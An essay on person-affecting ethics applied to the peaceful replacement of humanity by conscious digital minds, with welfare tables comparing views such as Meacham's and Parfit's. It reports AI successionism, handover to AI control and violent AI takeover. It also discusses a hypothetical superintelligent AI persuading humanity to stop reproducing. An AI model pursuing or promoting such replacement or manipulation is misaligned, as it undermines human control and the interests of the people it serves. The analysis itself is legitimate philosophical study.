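# Person-affecting ethics and the peaceful replacement of humanity

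## Person-affecting ethics and what peaceful replacement means

Person-affecting ethics is a family of views on which what is better or worse, or right or wrong, always depends on how particular people fare. These views belong to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will exist and who they will be. Most of its cases are familiar choices, such as whether to have a child, how fast to use up natural resources, or what to spend on safer roads. A stranger case is the peaceful replacement of humanity, in which humans stop having children, conscious artificial minds take over the world as the last generation ages, and nobody kills or coerces anyone. Everyone now alive lives exactly as long and as well as they would have otherwise, but later humans never come to exist. The case raises the question of whom, if anyone, the change has harmed.

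The peaceful replacement of humanity may seem to harm nobody, which might suggest that nothing bad has happened. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what harm is and on whether an outcome can be bad without harming anyone.

### Harm, wrong and bad

The leading definition of harm is comparative. As Nathan Hanna states it in *Harm* (2015), an event harms a person overall if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than she is as a result of it. The closest world is the one most like ours except that the event is missing. John Broome's *Should We Value Population?* (2005) treats death the same way, measuring the harm of dying now as the difference between how good your whole life would be if you went on living and how good it will be if you die now. If a life would have been worth 80 on some scale, and an accident ends it at 50, the accident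 did 30 units of harm.

Someone who is never conceived has no lifetime well-being, high or low, to subtract from the well-being she might have had. On this account, killing a person is therefore very different from never creating her, even if both leave the world one person short.

Philosophers disagree about how to define harm. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. The account seems to count Batman's change of mind as a harm to Robin, which critics find silly and Hanna accepts as a very small harm. Other philosophers drop the comparison. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Seana Shiffrin's example of a gold bar that falls on your head as a gift. Shiffrin holds that it harms you even if you end up richer and better off. These disputes do little to show that humans who never come to exist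 are harmed, because both examples involve someone who exists. Even a looser definition, which might count artificial minds as victims if their lives contained pain, would not count people who never exist.

Even if the change harms nobody, we need an extra premise to conclude that it wrongs nobody or that nothing bad has happened. People often confuse these three claims. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal wronged Smith but did not harm him overall, because it saved his life. An act can also harm someone without wronging them, as when a person uses justified force against an attacker in self-defence. And a theory that simply adds up happiness can rank one world as worse than another even when nobody in the worse world has anything to complain of.

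### Making people happy and making happy people

The person-affecting view supplies that premise. It holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for some particular person, and that an act is wrong only if it wrongs some particular person. Derek Parfit summarized it as "what is bad must be bad for someone". The view sets a necessary condition for badness and leaves open what makes an outcome good. Parfit himself thought it failed because of the non-identity problem, in which a choice that also determines who comes to exist can lead to worse lives without being worse for anyone.

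Much of the modern discussion starts from Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Critics had charged that utilitarians, who tell us to promote happiness, must want us to have as many happy children as possible. Narveson replied with a story about a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. The king means that a city of blissful Martians will soon become part of Fervia, which will raise the average without making any existing Fervian happier. Narveson argued that having a happy child raises the average in the same way. If N people have an average happiness of 1 and a child at 2 is added, the average rises to (N + 2)/(N + 1), but nobody has become happier. The child hasn't, because the child did not exist before and so was never less happy.

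Narveson later put the point in a 1973 line that Broome quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". He had already followed this view to its conclusion in the 1967 paper, where he finally asks whether a universe with people in it would be morally better than one without, and answers that, as such, it would not. He considers a preference for the universe with people a matter of taste.

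Broome called the second half of the slogan neutrality, the claim that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. The claim concerns only the new life itself, so effects on others, such as the parents' delight or a strain on the water supply, count as usual. It also covers subtraction, by which Broome means never creating someone, as opposed to killing them. As evidence that we believe it, he notes that economists who put a value on road safety leave out the descendants of the people saved, even though the descendants' combined well-being is far greater than that of the people saved. However, "neither better nor worse" cannot mean "exactly as good". Suppose a child would have a life at level 5 in one world, a life at level 6 in another, and no life in a third. If the first two worlds were each exactly as good as the third, they would be exactly as good as each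 other, but the child is plainly better off at 6. Broome shares the intuition but, with some regret, ultimately rejects it.

Almost no one is neutral about creating bad lives. The asymmetry, named by Jeff McMahan (1981) in *Problems of Population Theory*, is the claim that we have reason not to create a miserable life but no reason, for its own sake, to create a happy one. Narveson defended both halves by arguing that a duty can be broken only if someone suffers the breach. A couple who decline to have a happy child have let no one down, but if they knowingly have a miserable child, that child suffers. McMahan objected that if coming into existence can never benefit a child, it is hard to see how it can harm one, and then a strictly person-affecting theory supports only the half about happy lives. Johann Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, has since defended the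 whole asymmetry as a claim about our moral reasons. For artificial minds, the asymmetry would mean that the prospect of misery counts against making them, while the prospect of bliss does not count in favour.

The main rival is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, whoever has it. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian whom Narveson was answering, admitted to preferring a universe of two million happy beings over one of a million equally happy ones, and many people are inclined to agree. But the total view has well-known problems. McMahan notes that it could make expanding a population better even if everyone in the larger one were worse off than everyone in the smaller, and that it would normally make staying childless wrong. On the total view, it also doesn't matter whether the beings who have the well-being are biological or artificial,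 which leaves room for the philosopher Derek Shiller's argument that replacement would be good.

### Peaceful replacement

Peaceful replacement means that humans stop having children and digital minds take humanity's place, without anyone coercing people or cutting their lives short. Digital minds are artificial systems that the argument assumes are conscious and have lives that can go well or badly for them. Whether such systems could exist is a separate dispute.

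Peaceful replacement differs from a violent takeover by AI, which is morally a much easier case because it would deprive each of 8 billion people of the rest of their life. It also differs from the gradual change of humans into something else, though that border is harder to draw. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen (2023) imagines a far future with no human organisms but many billions of emulated minds, which descend from scans of *Homo sapiens* and have a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. He thinks many of us would hesitate to call that human extinction. And if people alive today could turn into such minds themselves, they would still be around to gain or lose by it, whereas in peaceful replacement the humans are gone and the digital minds are new individuals.

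Peaceful replacement also differs from humans living on under AI control. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses the word "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give ultimate control to an all-powerful AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a big AI lab who would prefer that to everybody dying. People under such a regime would go on having children, who could ask whether the handover had made their lives worse, whereas replacement leaves no later humans to ask that question.

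Some people in the AI industry now hope for an outcome of roughly this kind, which until recently was discussed mainly in seminars. Sigal Samuel, reporting for Vox in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), attended a symposium in New York in September 2025 on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness and may not be its best carrier. Over drinks, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told other attendees that it would be okay if humans did not survive at all. Samuel calls such people AI successionists, a term for those who think that AI should, or may rightly, succeed humanity. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher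 Émile P. Torres objects that the label is misleading because it leaves out a larger group. According to Torres, many in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still expect posthumans to supplant our species, and want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) cites the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated for a long time when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, said yes, and then wished for people who could change their "whole body".

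Faggella's torch argument values consciousness wherever it occurs, so it is not person-affecting and is much closer to the total view. Samuel's reply starts from something like the person-affecting idea, that value is always value to someone, and holds that humans are valuable to humans. People on either side can therefore accept that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and what follows from that idea depends on who will exist to do the valuing.

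Torres also distinguishes going extinct, the process or event of dying out, from being extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. A person may dread the pain of dying but feel little about being dead, or may dread both. If an asteroid killed everyone within a week, going extinct would be horrific, whatever one thought about the empty planet that followed. Peaceful replacement, at least as described, removes that horror. If something is still wrong with it, the problem must be either being extinct or some harm to the living that the description overlooks. On what Torres calls equivalence views, being extinct is never bad in itself.

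### The standard case

The three futures below differ only in who comes after the 8 billion humans now living. Each of those people has a lifetime well-being of 80 in all three, on a scale where zero is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

| | CONTINUE | REPLACE | EMPTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion humans now alive | 80 each | 80 each | 80 each |
| Those who follow | 10 billion humans at 80 each | 10 billion digital minds at 90 each | nobody |
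| Sum of well-being | 1,440 billion | 1,540 billion | 640 billion |

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how to measure a lifetime at 80, and putting humans and digital minds on one scale assumes a lot. Mogensen warns that digital minds might be so alien that it is very hard to say in advance what their lives would be like. The successors get 90 because the successionist case is most interesting if they do better than we would have done. The boldest assumption is the row of identical 80s, which means that the last humans lose nothing by being the last. Their totals don't fall when schools close for lack of children or when work is left half-finished with no heirs. Broome makes a similar assumption when he adds a single person to the world without affecting even her parents, and he calls it implausible. The assumption serves the same purpose here, to isolate the value of the lives that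 come later.

How we judge extinction also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Mogensen considers the possibility that, if humanity had escaped some disaster, the same cause would have destroyed it a little later, so the disaster did almost no harm. His solution is to imagine that cause removed as completely as possible while the rest of history stays the same. CONTINUE is the corresponding scenario for replacement, in which humans go on having children and nothing else goes wrong.

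Moving from CONTINUE to REPLACE removes 10 billion human lives that would have begun and adds 10 billion digital ones. The table includes EMPTY to separate these two changes. Anyone who thinks REPLACE is worse than CONTINUE can then say whether it is worse because the humans are missing, because the digital minds exist, or because one replaces the other.

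## The argument that nobody is wronged

In the standard case, no living human fares worse in REPLACE than in CONTINUE, and the later humans who would have fared well in CONTINUE never exist. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can build an argument on those facts:

1. An act wrongs only the people whom it makes worse off.
2. Peaceful replacement makes no living human worse off.
3. Humans who are never born do not exist, so nothing can make them worse off.
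4. Therefore, peaceful replacement wrongs nobody.

The list leaves out the digital minds, who will exist and could have complaints. In the standard case they have none, because their lives go very well. But if some of them were miserable, replacement would have victims and the argument would fail. It therefore also needs the premise that creating the digital minds does not wrong them.

### What supports the premises

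The premise that an act wrongs only the people it makes worse off comes from a view about what morality is for. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit contrasts an impersonal utilitarian principle, "We ought to increase happiness", with a person-affecting one, "It is better to do what affects people for the better". Narveson wanted the person-affecting kind. In his 1967 paper, he reasons that whenever someone has a duty, we must be able to say whose happiness is at stake. If eating a candy bar affects nobody else, then whether to eat it is not a moral question. We ought to keep our promises, but nobody concludes from this that we ought to make as many as possible. Similarly, Narveson thinks we have duties to people once they exist, but no duty to create more people so that we can have duties to them too.

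As worded, though, the premise is too strong. The airline agent who refused Smith a ticket because of his race wronged him, even though the refusal saved his life. Living people might likewise have a complaint about a replacement that did not reduce their well-being, for instance if a handful of companies arranged it without asking them. A safer premise is that an act cannot wrong someone who never exists. This covers the humans who would never be born, but for the living the argument also has to assume that nobody deceives them, slights them or makes their lives go worse.

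In the standard case, the premise that the living are no worse off is true by stipulation. Real people might find it traumatic to be the last generation, and the premise would then be false for them.

Most of the dispute is about people who are never born. Narveson considers the sentence "Hiram Jones ought to be born". If the name refers to someone, he is born at some time, so whether he should be born is already settled. If it refers to no one, the sentence isn't about anybody. Prospective parents can sensibly ask whether to have a child who would bring peace to the world, but then they are asking about benefits to everyone else. Decades later, in *Population and Having Children Now*, Narveson still held that parents do not confer life on their child, because before the child exists there is no one to confer it on.

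Common opinion about childlessness also supports this argument. Broome describes a couple who decide not to have a child because they think their own lives will go better without one, although the child would certainly have a good life. Few people would think the couple acts wrongly. Broome thinks this is because most of us see no reason for them to have the child, rather than a reason that their own interests outweigh.

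Some philosophers reject the premise. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, argues that causing someone to have a good life gives her a noncomparative benefit, which is good for her without being better for her than the alternative. He also argues that we have a moral reason to confer such benefits. S. J. Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek argue against the premise too, on the ground that possible people might have a claim to exist.

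A defender of the argument can concede McMahan's point and rebuild the argument. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, agrees with McMahan that possible people matter for their own sake, and even holds that never existing is a real loss to someone who would have been happy. But under her "loss distinction thesis", a person's loss in a possible world counts against that world only if the person exists there at some time. If a car hits you, your loss counts against the world in which it happens, whereas the loss of never existing may be far greater but does not count against the world without you.

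Roberts uses an example to show that the distinction isn't arbitrary. Suppose you are holding a bobcat kitten and leave it to suffer. You could not make up for this by creating another, happy kitten, or even twenty. If failing to create a kitten were the same sort of loss as neglecting one, it is hard to see why twenty new kittens would not be enough. One might answer that losses of existence count for something, but much less than ordinary losses. Roberts complains that people who take this middle position tend not to say how many losses of existence equal one ordinary loss. The complaint is fair but not decisive, since there can be an exchange rate even if nobody knows what it is. She presents her thesis as a serious contender rather than as proven, which seems about right.

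### Whether anyone must continue the species

In his 1967 paper, Narveson allows one case in which people might have a duty to have children, when the existing population would suffer if it did not grow. Even then, they would owe the duty to people already here. He returned to the subject in *On the survival of mankind* (1983), and by the time of *Population and Having Children Now* he had given up utilitarianism. In that later paper he also accepts that good lives are a good thing and that the prospect of one is a reason to have a child. But he thinks others may interfere with someone's choice about children only if the choice would hurt actual people. He therefore still denies that there is an enforceable duty to continue the species, even though he no longer treats good lives as morally neutral. He adds that human life should continue where people want it to.

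The usual test of such views is a thought experiment by Jonathan Glover. In *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977), he imagined a drug that would make people infertile, but so happy that they would not mind having no children. If everyone took it, they would be the last generation. Glover thought that ending the human race would be about the worst thing anyone could do, and he thought the case showed that we cannot judge acts only by how they affect people.

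The drug tests the intuition against extinction more severely than the standard case does, because it makes the living better off instead of leaving them as they were. In Roberts's version, existing people have a well-being of 8 without the drug and 10 with it, and a great many later people would have had 10 if enough of the living had declined it. McMahan agrees with Glover that taking the drug makes things worse. Since everyone alive gains, he infers that the badness must have to do with the people who never get to live. A defender of the no-harm argument concludes from the same numbers that nothing bad has happened, because everyone who ever exists gains. Roberts doubts that we can grasp the case intuitively, since we have to imagine getting well-being from a drug and not being terribly bothered about being the last people.

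Someone can approve of the drug without holding a person-affecting view. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that on the best accounts, extinction is bad because of the well-being it prevents, but that large enough gains to the present generation can offset this loss. Using the numbers from the standard case, a drug that led to EMPTY would have to raise each of the 8 billion living people from 80 to 180 to make up for the 800 billion units that later humans would have had in CONTINUE. The no-harm argument, by contrast, does not require the living to gain anything.

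Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion without utilitarian premises in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. To apply the test, we compare individuals' objections to permitting the act with others' objections to forbidding it. The objections must be personal, meaning that they concern how the principle would affect someone in a particular position, and we may not add up many people's small complaints to outweigh one person's serious one.

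Finneron-Burns considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong. The first is that it would prevent a vast number of people from being born. She rejects this because nobody is ever in the position of never existing, so there is no one on whose behalf to reject a principle permitting extinction. The second is that it would end rational life and civilisation. She rejects this too, because the loss is impersonal, and on Scanlon's theory the value of such things can ground an objection only through what they mean for particular people. Johann Frick, who thinks humanity valuable for its own sake, would accept this second reason. Finneron-Burns accepts the other two because they are complaints a living person could make. Extinction could bring physical suffering or early death, and it could cause psychological trauma, as when people cannot have the children they want or despair because nobody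 will come after them.

On her account, then, whether extinction is wrong depends on how it comes about. A principle that allowed people to release a lethal virus would be easy to reject, but if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody minded, there would be no grounds to reject a principle that allowed it. In the standard case nobody suffers, dies early or despairs, so neither of the remaining reasons applies.

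Torres's distinction between equivalence views and further-loss views generalises the disagreement. On an equivalence view, there is nothing bad about being extinct, so if a disaster kills everyone over the course of a week, the badness grows with each death and stops growing when the last person dies. On a further-loss view, the absence of humanity afterwards is a loss beyond any harm done in dying out, so the badness jumps when the last person dies. Parfit thought this jump was large. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone, and held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war.

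Torres defends a qualified equivalence view and has applied it to a case very close to peaceful replacement, in which a superintelligent AI persuades everyone that having children is wrong and humanity dies out over the next 120 years. If the AI did this with good arguments and without coercion, an equivalence theorist would have nothing to object to. Yet Torres is a fierce critic of people who hope for replacement. These positions are consistent because, on an equivalence view, a violent extinction would still be the worst possible catastrophe, and Torres considers voluntary extinction improbable.

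### From wronging nobody to doing nothing wrong

Someone could accept that peaceful replacement wrongs nobody and still think it wrong. Concluding that it is permissible requires the further premise that every wrong is a wrong to someone. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick would have rejected that premise. He saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but he thought it would be the greatest of conceivable crimes if everyone refused to have children. That crime would prevent a great deal of happiness, but it would have no victim.

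Contractualism does not supply the premise either. Scanlon offered his theory as an account of what we owe to each other, and he accepted that people also use "wrong" more broadly, for example about the pointless destruction of nature. So if Finneron-Burns's argument succeeds, it shows only that a harmless extinction would breach no obligation to anyone. It leaves open whether we have obligations of another kind, which is what Sidgwick and Narveson disagree about.

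Roberts defends an existence condition that is strong enough to close the gap because it covers both bad outcomes and wrong acts. Under this condition, one world is worse than another, and a choice made in it is wrong, only if some person who exists in it at some time is worse off there than in some available alternative. That alternative need not be the world under comparison. Suppose the builders of the digital minds could have given those same minds lives at 95 but gave them lives at 90. The minds in REPLACE would then be worse off than they might have been, and the condition would no longer rule out that creating them in that state was wrong, even though 90 is a splendid life and no human has lost anything.

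### Permission to leave nobody behind

Even if every step succeeds, the argument shows only that people may replace humanity, not that they have a reason to. If the good lives that later humans would have had do not count in favour of CONTINUE, then the good lives that digital minds would have do not count in favour of REPLACE. A successionist therefore cannot consistently dismiss the missing humans because they never exist and then recommend replacement because the successors would flourish. That recommendation requires something like the total view, which also counts the missing humans.

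The argument also works without any successors. The same 8 billion people have 80 each in EMPTY as in REPLACE, and in both cases the humans who would have followed them never exist. So by this argument, if it is permissible to replace humanity, it is also permissible to end it and leave nothing.

The same goes for successors that turn out to be unconscious, such as machines that run the factories and write the symphonies while nobody experiences anything. Mistaking those machines for the digital minds of the standard case would be a disaster on the total view, because 900 billion units of well-being would be missing, but it would not matter on the no-harm argument. Most people who hope for a worthy successor care a great deal about whether AI can be conscious, but for this argument the question matters only because conscious successors might be miserable.

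One could prefer REPLACE to EMPTY on other grounds. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that if "humanity" means our abilities and achievements rather than our species, humanity could continue without any humans. But valuing that continuation for its own sake appeals to an impersonal reason, and her contractualist test excludes such reasons.

Critics think the argument must be wrong because it also permits an empty world. They are more confident that EMPTY is worse than CONTINUE than they are of any of the premises, so they conclude that one of the premises must be false, even before deciding which. Roberts reports that McMahan thinks extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer believes that we have about as much reason to settle planets throughout the galaxy and bring about trillions of happy lives as we have to prevent trillions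 of miserable ones. On that view, treating CONTINUE and EMPTY as equals is an enormous mistake.

Defenders accept the empty world partly because rejecting it has unwelcome implications. McMahan acknowledges this in a 2024 paper that Roberts discusses. He writes that if our reason to create well-off people is weak, then our reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe. If the first reason is strong, people will have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. Roberts also worries that if extinction is the worst outcome of all, it could be right to make everyone now alive much worse off for a tiny chance that the species survives forever. A defender can avoid both results by saying that what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or will exist, and that leaving the world empty fails no one.

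This position is reasonable as long as every life in CONTINUE is good, as the standard case assumes, but real populations include some people whose lives are wretched. McMahan imagines settling a distant planet with a great many people at +10 and a much smaller number at −10. If the asymmetry holds, only the misery counts, so we seem to have a duty to leave the planet empty, and the same reasoning would apply to having children on Earth. Roberts replies that settling the planet is permissible because each possible settler has a very good chance of a good life. She compares it to taking a gamble for your own child that will probably make the child's life much better but has a small chance of making it worse than nothing. But she also grants that the settled world is a worse outcome than the empty one.

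If one in a hundred of the 10 billion later humans in the standard case had a life not worth living, continuing the species would still be permissible, but EMPTY would be the better outcome under that ranking. This is much harder to accept than indifference between the two. The same would be true of REPLACE if even a few of the digital minds were miserable.

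## What different person-affecting views say about the same case

Most person-affecting views start from the slogan that what is bad must be bad for someone, though some relax it to compare different people. They disagree about which people to count and whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. In the standard case, some answers to these questions imply that neither CONTINUE nor REPLACE is better, while others imply that humanity has a reason to make room for digital minds.

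Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, adds a second clause to the slogan: if an outcome is better for someone and worse for no one, then it is better. Neither clause is very controversial when the same people exist in both outcomes. The difficulty is whether an outcome in which Peter exists is better for him than one in which he doesn't. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2010) write that the implications "differ radically" depending on the answer. In the standard case, 20 billion individuals are in Peter's position: the 10 billion later humans who exist only in CONTINUE and the 10 billion digital minds who exist only in REPLACE.

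### Views that leave some people out of the sum

On presentism, only people who exist at the time of the choice count. If we measure the value of an outcome by adding up their lifetime well-being, all three futures are worth 640 billion, because the 8 billion living humans have 80 each in every one. A presentist is therefore indifferent between them.

Greaves, in *Population axiology*, finds few if any serious defenders of presentism. An obvious reason is that the view ignores the welfare of people who don't exist yet. If we must choose between two future populations of the same size, one with blissful lives and one with hellish lives, a presentist has to call the two outcomes equally good. Likewise, the presentist's total for REPLACE would still be 640 billion if the digital minds had lives at −90 instead of 90.

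Necessitarianism counts only the people who exist whichever option we choose. David Heyd has advocated it, and Peter Singer has discussed it with sympathy. In the standard case the necessary people are the same 8 billion, so the sums are the same as before. Necessitarianism and presentism give different answers when future people are certain to exist. Suppose engineers will definitely create a particular set of 10 billion digital minds, and the only open question is whether those minds will live at 90 or at 30. A presentist ignores them because they don't exist yet, while a necessitarian counts them and prefers the better lives by 600 billion units.

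But if the engineers could also choose not to create the minds, the minds are no longer necessary people, and the necessitarian becomes indifferent between giving them 90 and giving them 30. Greaves uses a case with this structure against the view. It is hard to believe that treating someone well stops being better than treating them badly once never creating them is also an option.

Actualism counts everyone who has existed, exists now or will in fact exist. In *The Need for Merely Possible People*, Gustafsson (2024) states a version on which one outcome is at least as good as another if and only if the total well-being of the actual people who exist in the first is at least as great as the total well-being of the actual people who exist in the second. To apply this rule, we need to know which future will happen. If humans go on having children, the later humans are actual and the digital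 minds are merely possible, so CONTINUE scores 1,440 billion and the other two futures score 640 billion. If digital minds replace us, REPLACE scores 1,540 billion and the others score 640 billion. If nobody follows us, all three score 640 billion.

So whichever future we choose, we were permitted to choose it. In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer endorses this result for a single happy child, Joy. If we create Joy, creating her was obligatory, and we should look back with gladness. If we don't, either choice was permissible, and we should feel something closer to ambivalence. The result is stranger for whole populations. The digital minds in REPLACE could look back and correctly judge that replacing humanity had been obligatory, while the later humans in CONTINUE could correctly judge that replacement would have been wrong.

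Greaves objects that whether one outcome is better than another should not depend on which one happens. Suppose the successors had lives at 10. If we created them, REPLACE would score 740 billion against 640 billion for CONTINUE. An actualist would then have to say we were right to create 10 billion lives at 10 instead of 10 billion at 80.

### Comparing each person with herself

Comparativists take two outcomes at a time and ask how much better or worse off each person is in one than in the other. On the strict, narrow version, people who exist in only one of the two outcomes don't count. To compare REPLACE with CONTINUE, we add up the differences for the 8 billion people who exist in both. Each difference is 80 − 80 = 0, so neither future is better than the other. For the same reason, neither is better or worse than EMPTY.

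A narrow comparativist should say only that none of the three futures is better or worse than the others. Broome's example of a child who could live at level 5 or level 6 shows why it doesn't follow that the three are exactly equally good.

Working in pairs solves the necessitarian's problem, because 90 beats 30 for the same minds whether or not we could have left them uncreated. But it can make the ranking go round in a circle. Arrhenius imagines three groups and three outcomes, with two of the groups in each outcome. With illustrative numbers, the outcomes might look like this:

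| | Group x | Group y | Group z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 10 | 5 | absent |
| Outcome B | absent | 10 | 5 |
| Outcome C | 5 | absent | 10 |

Only group y exists in both A and B, and it does better in B, so B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B, and A is better than C. This cycle doesn't arise in the standard case, because only the living appear in more than one future. It might arise in a choice between several plans for building digital minds if some of the same minds would exist under different plans.

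### Comparing different people with each other

Narrow views compare a person's welfare only with her own welfare in other outcomes, while wide views also compare the welfare of different people who would exist in different outcomes. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* illustrates the difference with a choice between creating Healthy, with a life at welfare level 100, and Unhealthy, a different person with a life at welfare level 1. On a narrow view we may create either, because neither would be better off if we created the other. On a wide view we must create Healthy. Thornley argues in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) that both kinds of view have serious problems, but many people find the wide view's verdict in this case much easier to accept.

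The reasoning in Healthy and Unhealthy extends easily to replacement. If we ought to create one person at welfare level 100 instead of a different person at level 1, then perhaps we ought to create a digital mind at level 90 instead of a human at level 80.

Parfit's wide principle leads to this conclusion because it counts a good life as a benefit to the person who lives it, even if that person would otherwise never have existed. We then compare how much each outcome would benefit the people in it, whoever they are. People alive now fare the same in every future, so we can leave them out. The later humans in CONTINUE receive 800 billion units of benefit, the digital minds in REPLACE receive 900 billion, and in EMPTY there is nobody else to receive any. If we go by total benefit, REPLACE is best and EMPTY is worst, as on the total view.

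One might question whether this is still a person-affecting view. Thornley points out that if we define such views by the slogan alone, even total utilitarianism qualifies, provided we assume that existing can be better for someone than not existing. Arrhenius's *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction* examines what follows from that assumption. Broome rejects it. He argues that if living were better for a woman than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her, but if she had never lived, there would have been no one for it to be worse for.

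Spencer replies that a living person can prefer a world in which she never exists, although she has no preferences in that world. Similarly, a world can be better or worse for her, judged by the interests she actually has, even if she has no interests there. On this view, a digital mind in REPLACE can truly say that replacement was better for it than CONTINUE would have been. But this doesn't obviously give us a reason to create that mind, because if we never create it, it has no actual interests by which to judge.

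### Meacham's counterpart view

Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* offers a wide view that does not require existence to be a benefit. His rule is to do as little harm as possible. A person's peak is the highest well-being she has in any available outcome, counting outcomes where she doesn't exist as zero. The harm in an outcome is the total amount by which the people who exist in it fall short of their peaks.

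What makes the view wide is how Meacham decides who counts as the same person. For moral purposes, he matches people in different outcomes under four conditions:

1. Each person has at most one match in another outcome, and no two people share a match.
2. People who already exist at the time of the choice are matched with themselves.
3. As many people as possible have a match.
4. Among the matchings that remain, we use one that makes the harm as small as possible.

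Meacham uses this to solve one of Parfit's cases. A 14-year-old girl can have a child now, who will have a hard life worth +5, or wait and have a different child, whose life will be worth +10. If we treat the two children as different people, having the child now harms nobody. But Meacham's conditions match them, so having the child now does 5 units of harm, and the girl ought to wait.

In the standard case, the living are matched with themselves and the 10 billion later humans are matched with the 10 billion digital minds. Each later human has 80 in CONTINUE, but her peak is 90 because her digital counterpart has 90 in REPLACE. CONTINUE therefore does 10 × 10 billion = 100 billion units of harm, while REPLACE and EMPTY do none. On Meacham's view, it would be wrong to continue the human species but permissible to replace it or leave the world empty.

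If REPLACE were not available, CONTINUE would do no harm and would be permissible. So on Meacham's view, the mere possibility of creating happier minds makes it wrong to go on having happy children, though having no successors at all would still be permissible. Greaves discusses this sort of result under Jacob Ross's name for it, the "problem of improvable life avoidance". I think this is a much stronger objection to Meacham's view than to replacement itself, since the view makes it wrong to create 10 billion lives at 80 without requiring anyone to create the lives at 90.

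A defender of CONTINUE might answer that humans and digital minds are too different to match. Meacham's four conditions don't refer to what kind of being anyone is, though he allows that further matching conditions might improve them. A ban on matching humans with machines would have to take priority over the third condition, because the digital minds are the only possible matches for the later humans. With such a ban, none of the three futures would do any harm, and all would be permissible. But the ban needs a defence, because Meacham matches the girl's two possible children even though they are also different people.

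Meacham's view does not always favour the outcome with the larger total. Suppose there were a trillion successors at 10 each. Their total would be 10,000 billion units, far more than the later humans' 800 billion, so the total view would favour replacement. On Meacham's view, 10 billion of those successors would have human counterparts at 80. Each would fall 70 short of her peak, so REPLACE would do 700 billion units of harm and CONTINUE would do none.

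In *Repugnance and replacement*, St. Jules (2024) prefers an approach derived from the economist Partha Dasgupta. First we discard any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people, and then we choose the remaining outcome that is best for the necessary people. In the standard case, the first step discards CONTINUE, because REPLACE also has 18 billion people and they are better off. The second step leaves a tie between REPLACE and EMPTY. However, one extra digital mind would make the numbers unequal, so the first step would discard nothing and all three futures would tie. St. Jules acknowledges this weakness and suggests discarding any outcome that is worse under each of a range of plausible theories.

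The table below gives the verdicts in billions of units. For Meacham's view the figures are harms, so lower is better.

| View | CONTINUE | REPLACE | EMPTY | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | 640 | 640 | 640 | All equally good |
| Necessitarianism | 640 | 640 | 640 | All equally good |
| Actualism, if we choose CONTINUE | 1,440 | 640 | 640 | Only CONTINUE is permissible |
| Actualism, if we choose REPLACE | 640 | 1,540 | 640 | Only REPLACE is permissible |
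| Actualism, if we choose EMPTY | 640 | 640 | 640 | All permissible |
| Narrow comparativism | no difference | no difference | no difference | None better or worse |
| Parfit's wide principle (total benefit) | 1,440 | 1,540 | 640 | REPLACE best, EMPTY worst |
| Meacham's counterpart view (harm) | 100 | 0 | 0 | CONTINUE wrong, the others permissible |
| Total view | 1,440 | 1,540 | 640 | REPLACE best, EMPTY worst |

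### If replacement costs the living a little

Now suppose replacement leaves each living human 1 unit worse off, at 79 instead of 80. Presentists and necessitarians give REPLACE 632 billion and the other two futures 640 billion, so they oppose it. Narrow comparativists also oppose it, because REPLACE is worse for 8 billion people and better for nobody who counts. Raising each successor's welfare from 90 to 9,000 would not change any of these verdicts.

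Actualism is an exception, because if we go ahead with replacement, the successors are actual, and their 900 billion units far outweigh the 8 billion that the living lose. Thornley also describes "soft" views, on which very good new lives can make it permissible, but never obligatory, to leave existing people worse off. On a soft view, replacement could be permissible despite the loss to the living if the successors were happy enough.

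Parfit's wide principle counts the loss to the living along with everyone else's gains and losses. The successors gain 100 billion units more than the later humans would have, so replacement is better as long as each of the 8 billion living people loses less than 12.5 units. Meacham's view again gives an odder result. REPLACE now does 8 billion units of harm and CONTINUE still does 100 billion, so REPLACE is the better option if those are the only two. But EMPTY does no harm, so it is obligatory if it is available.

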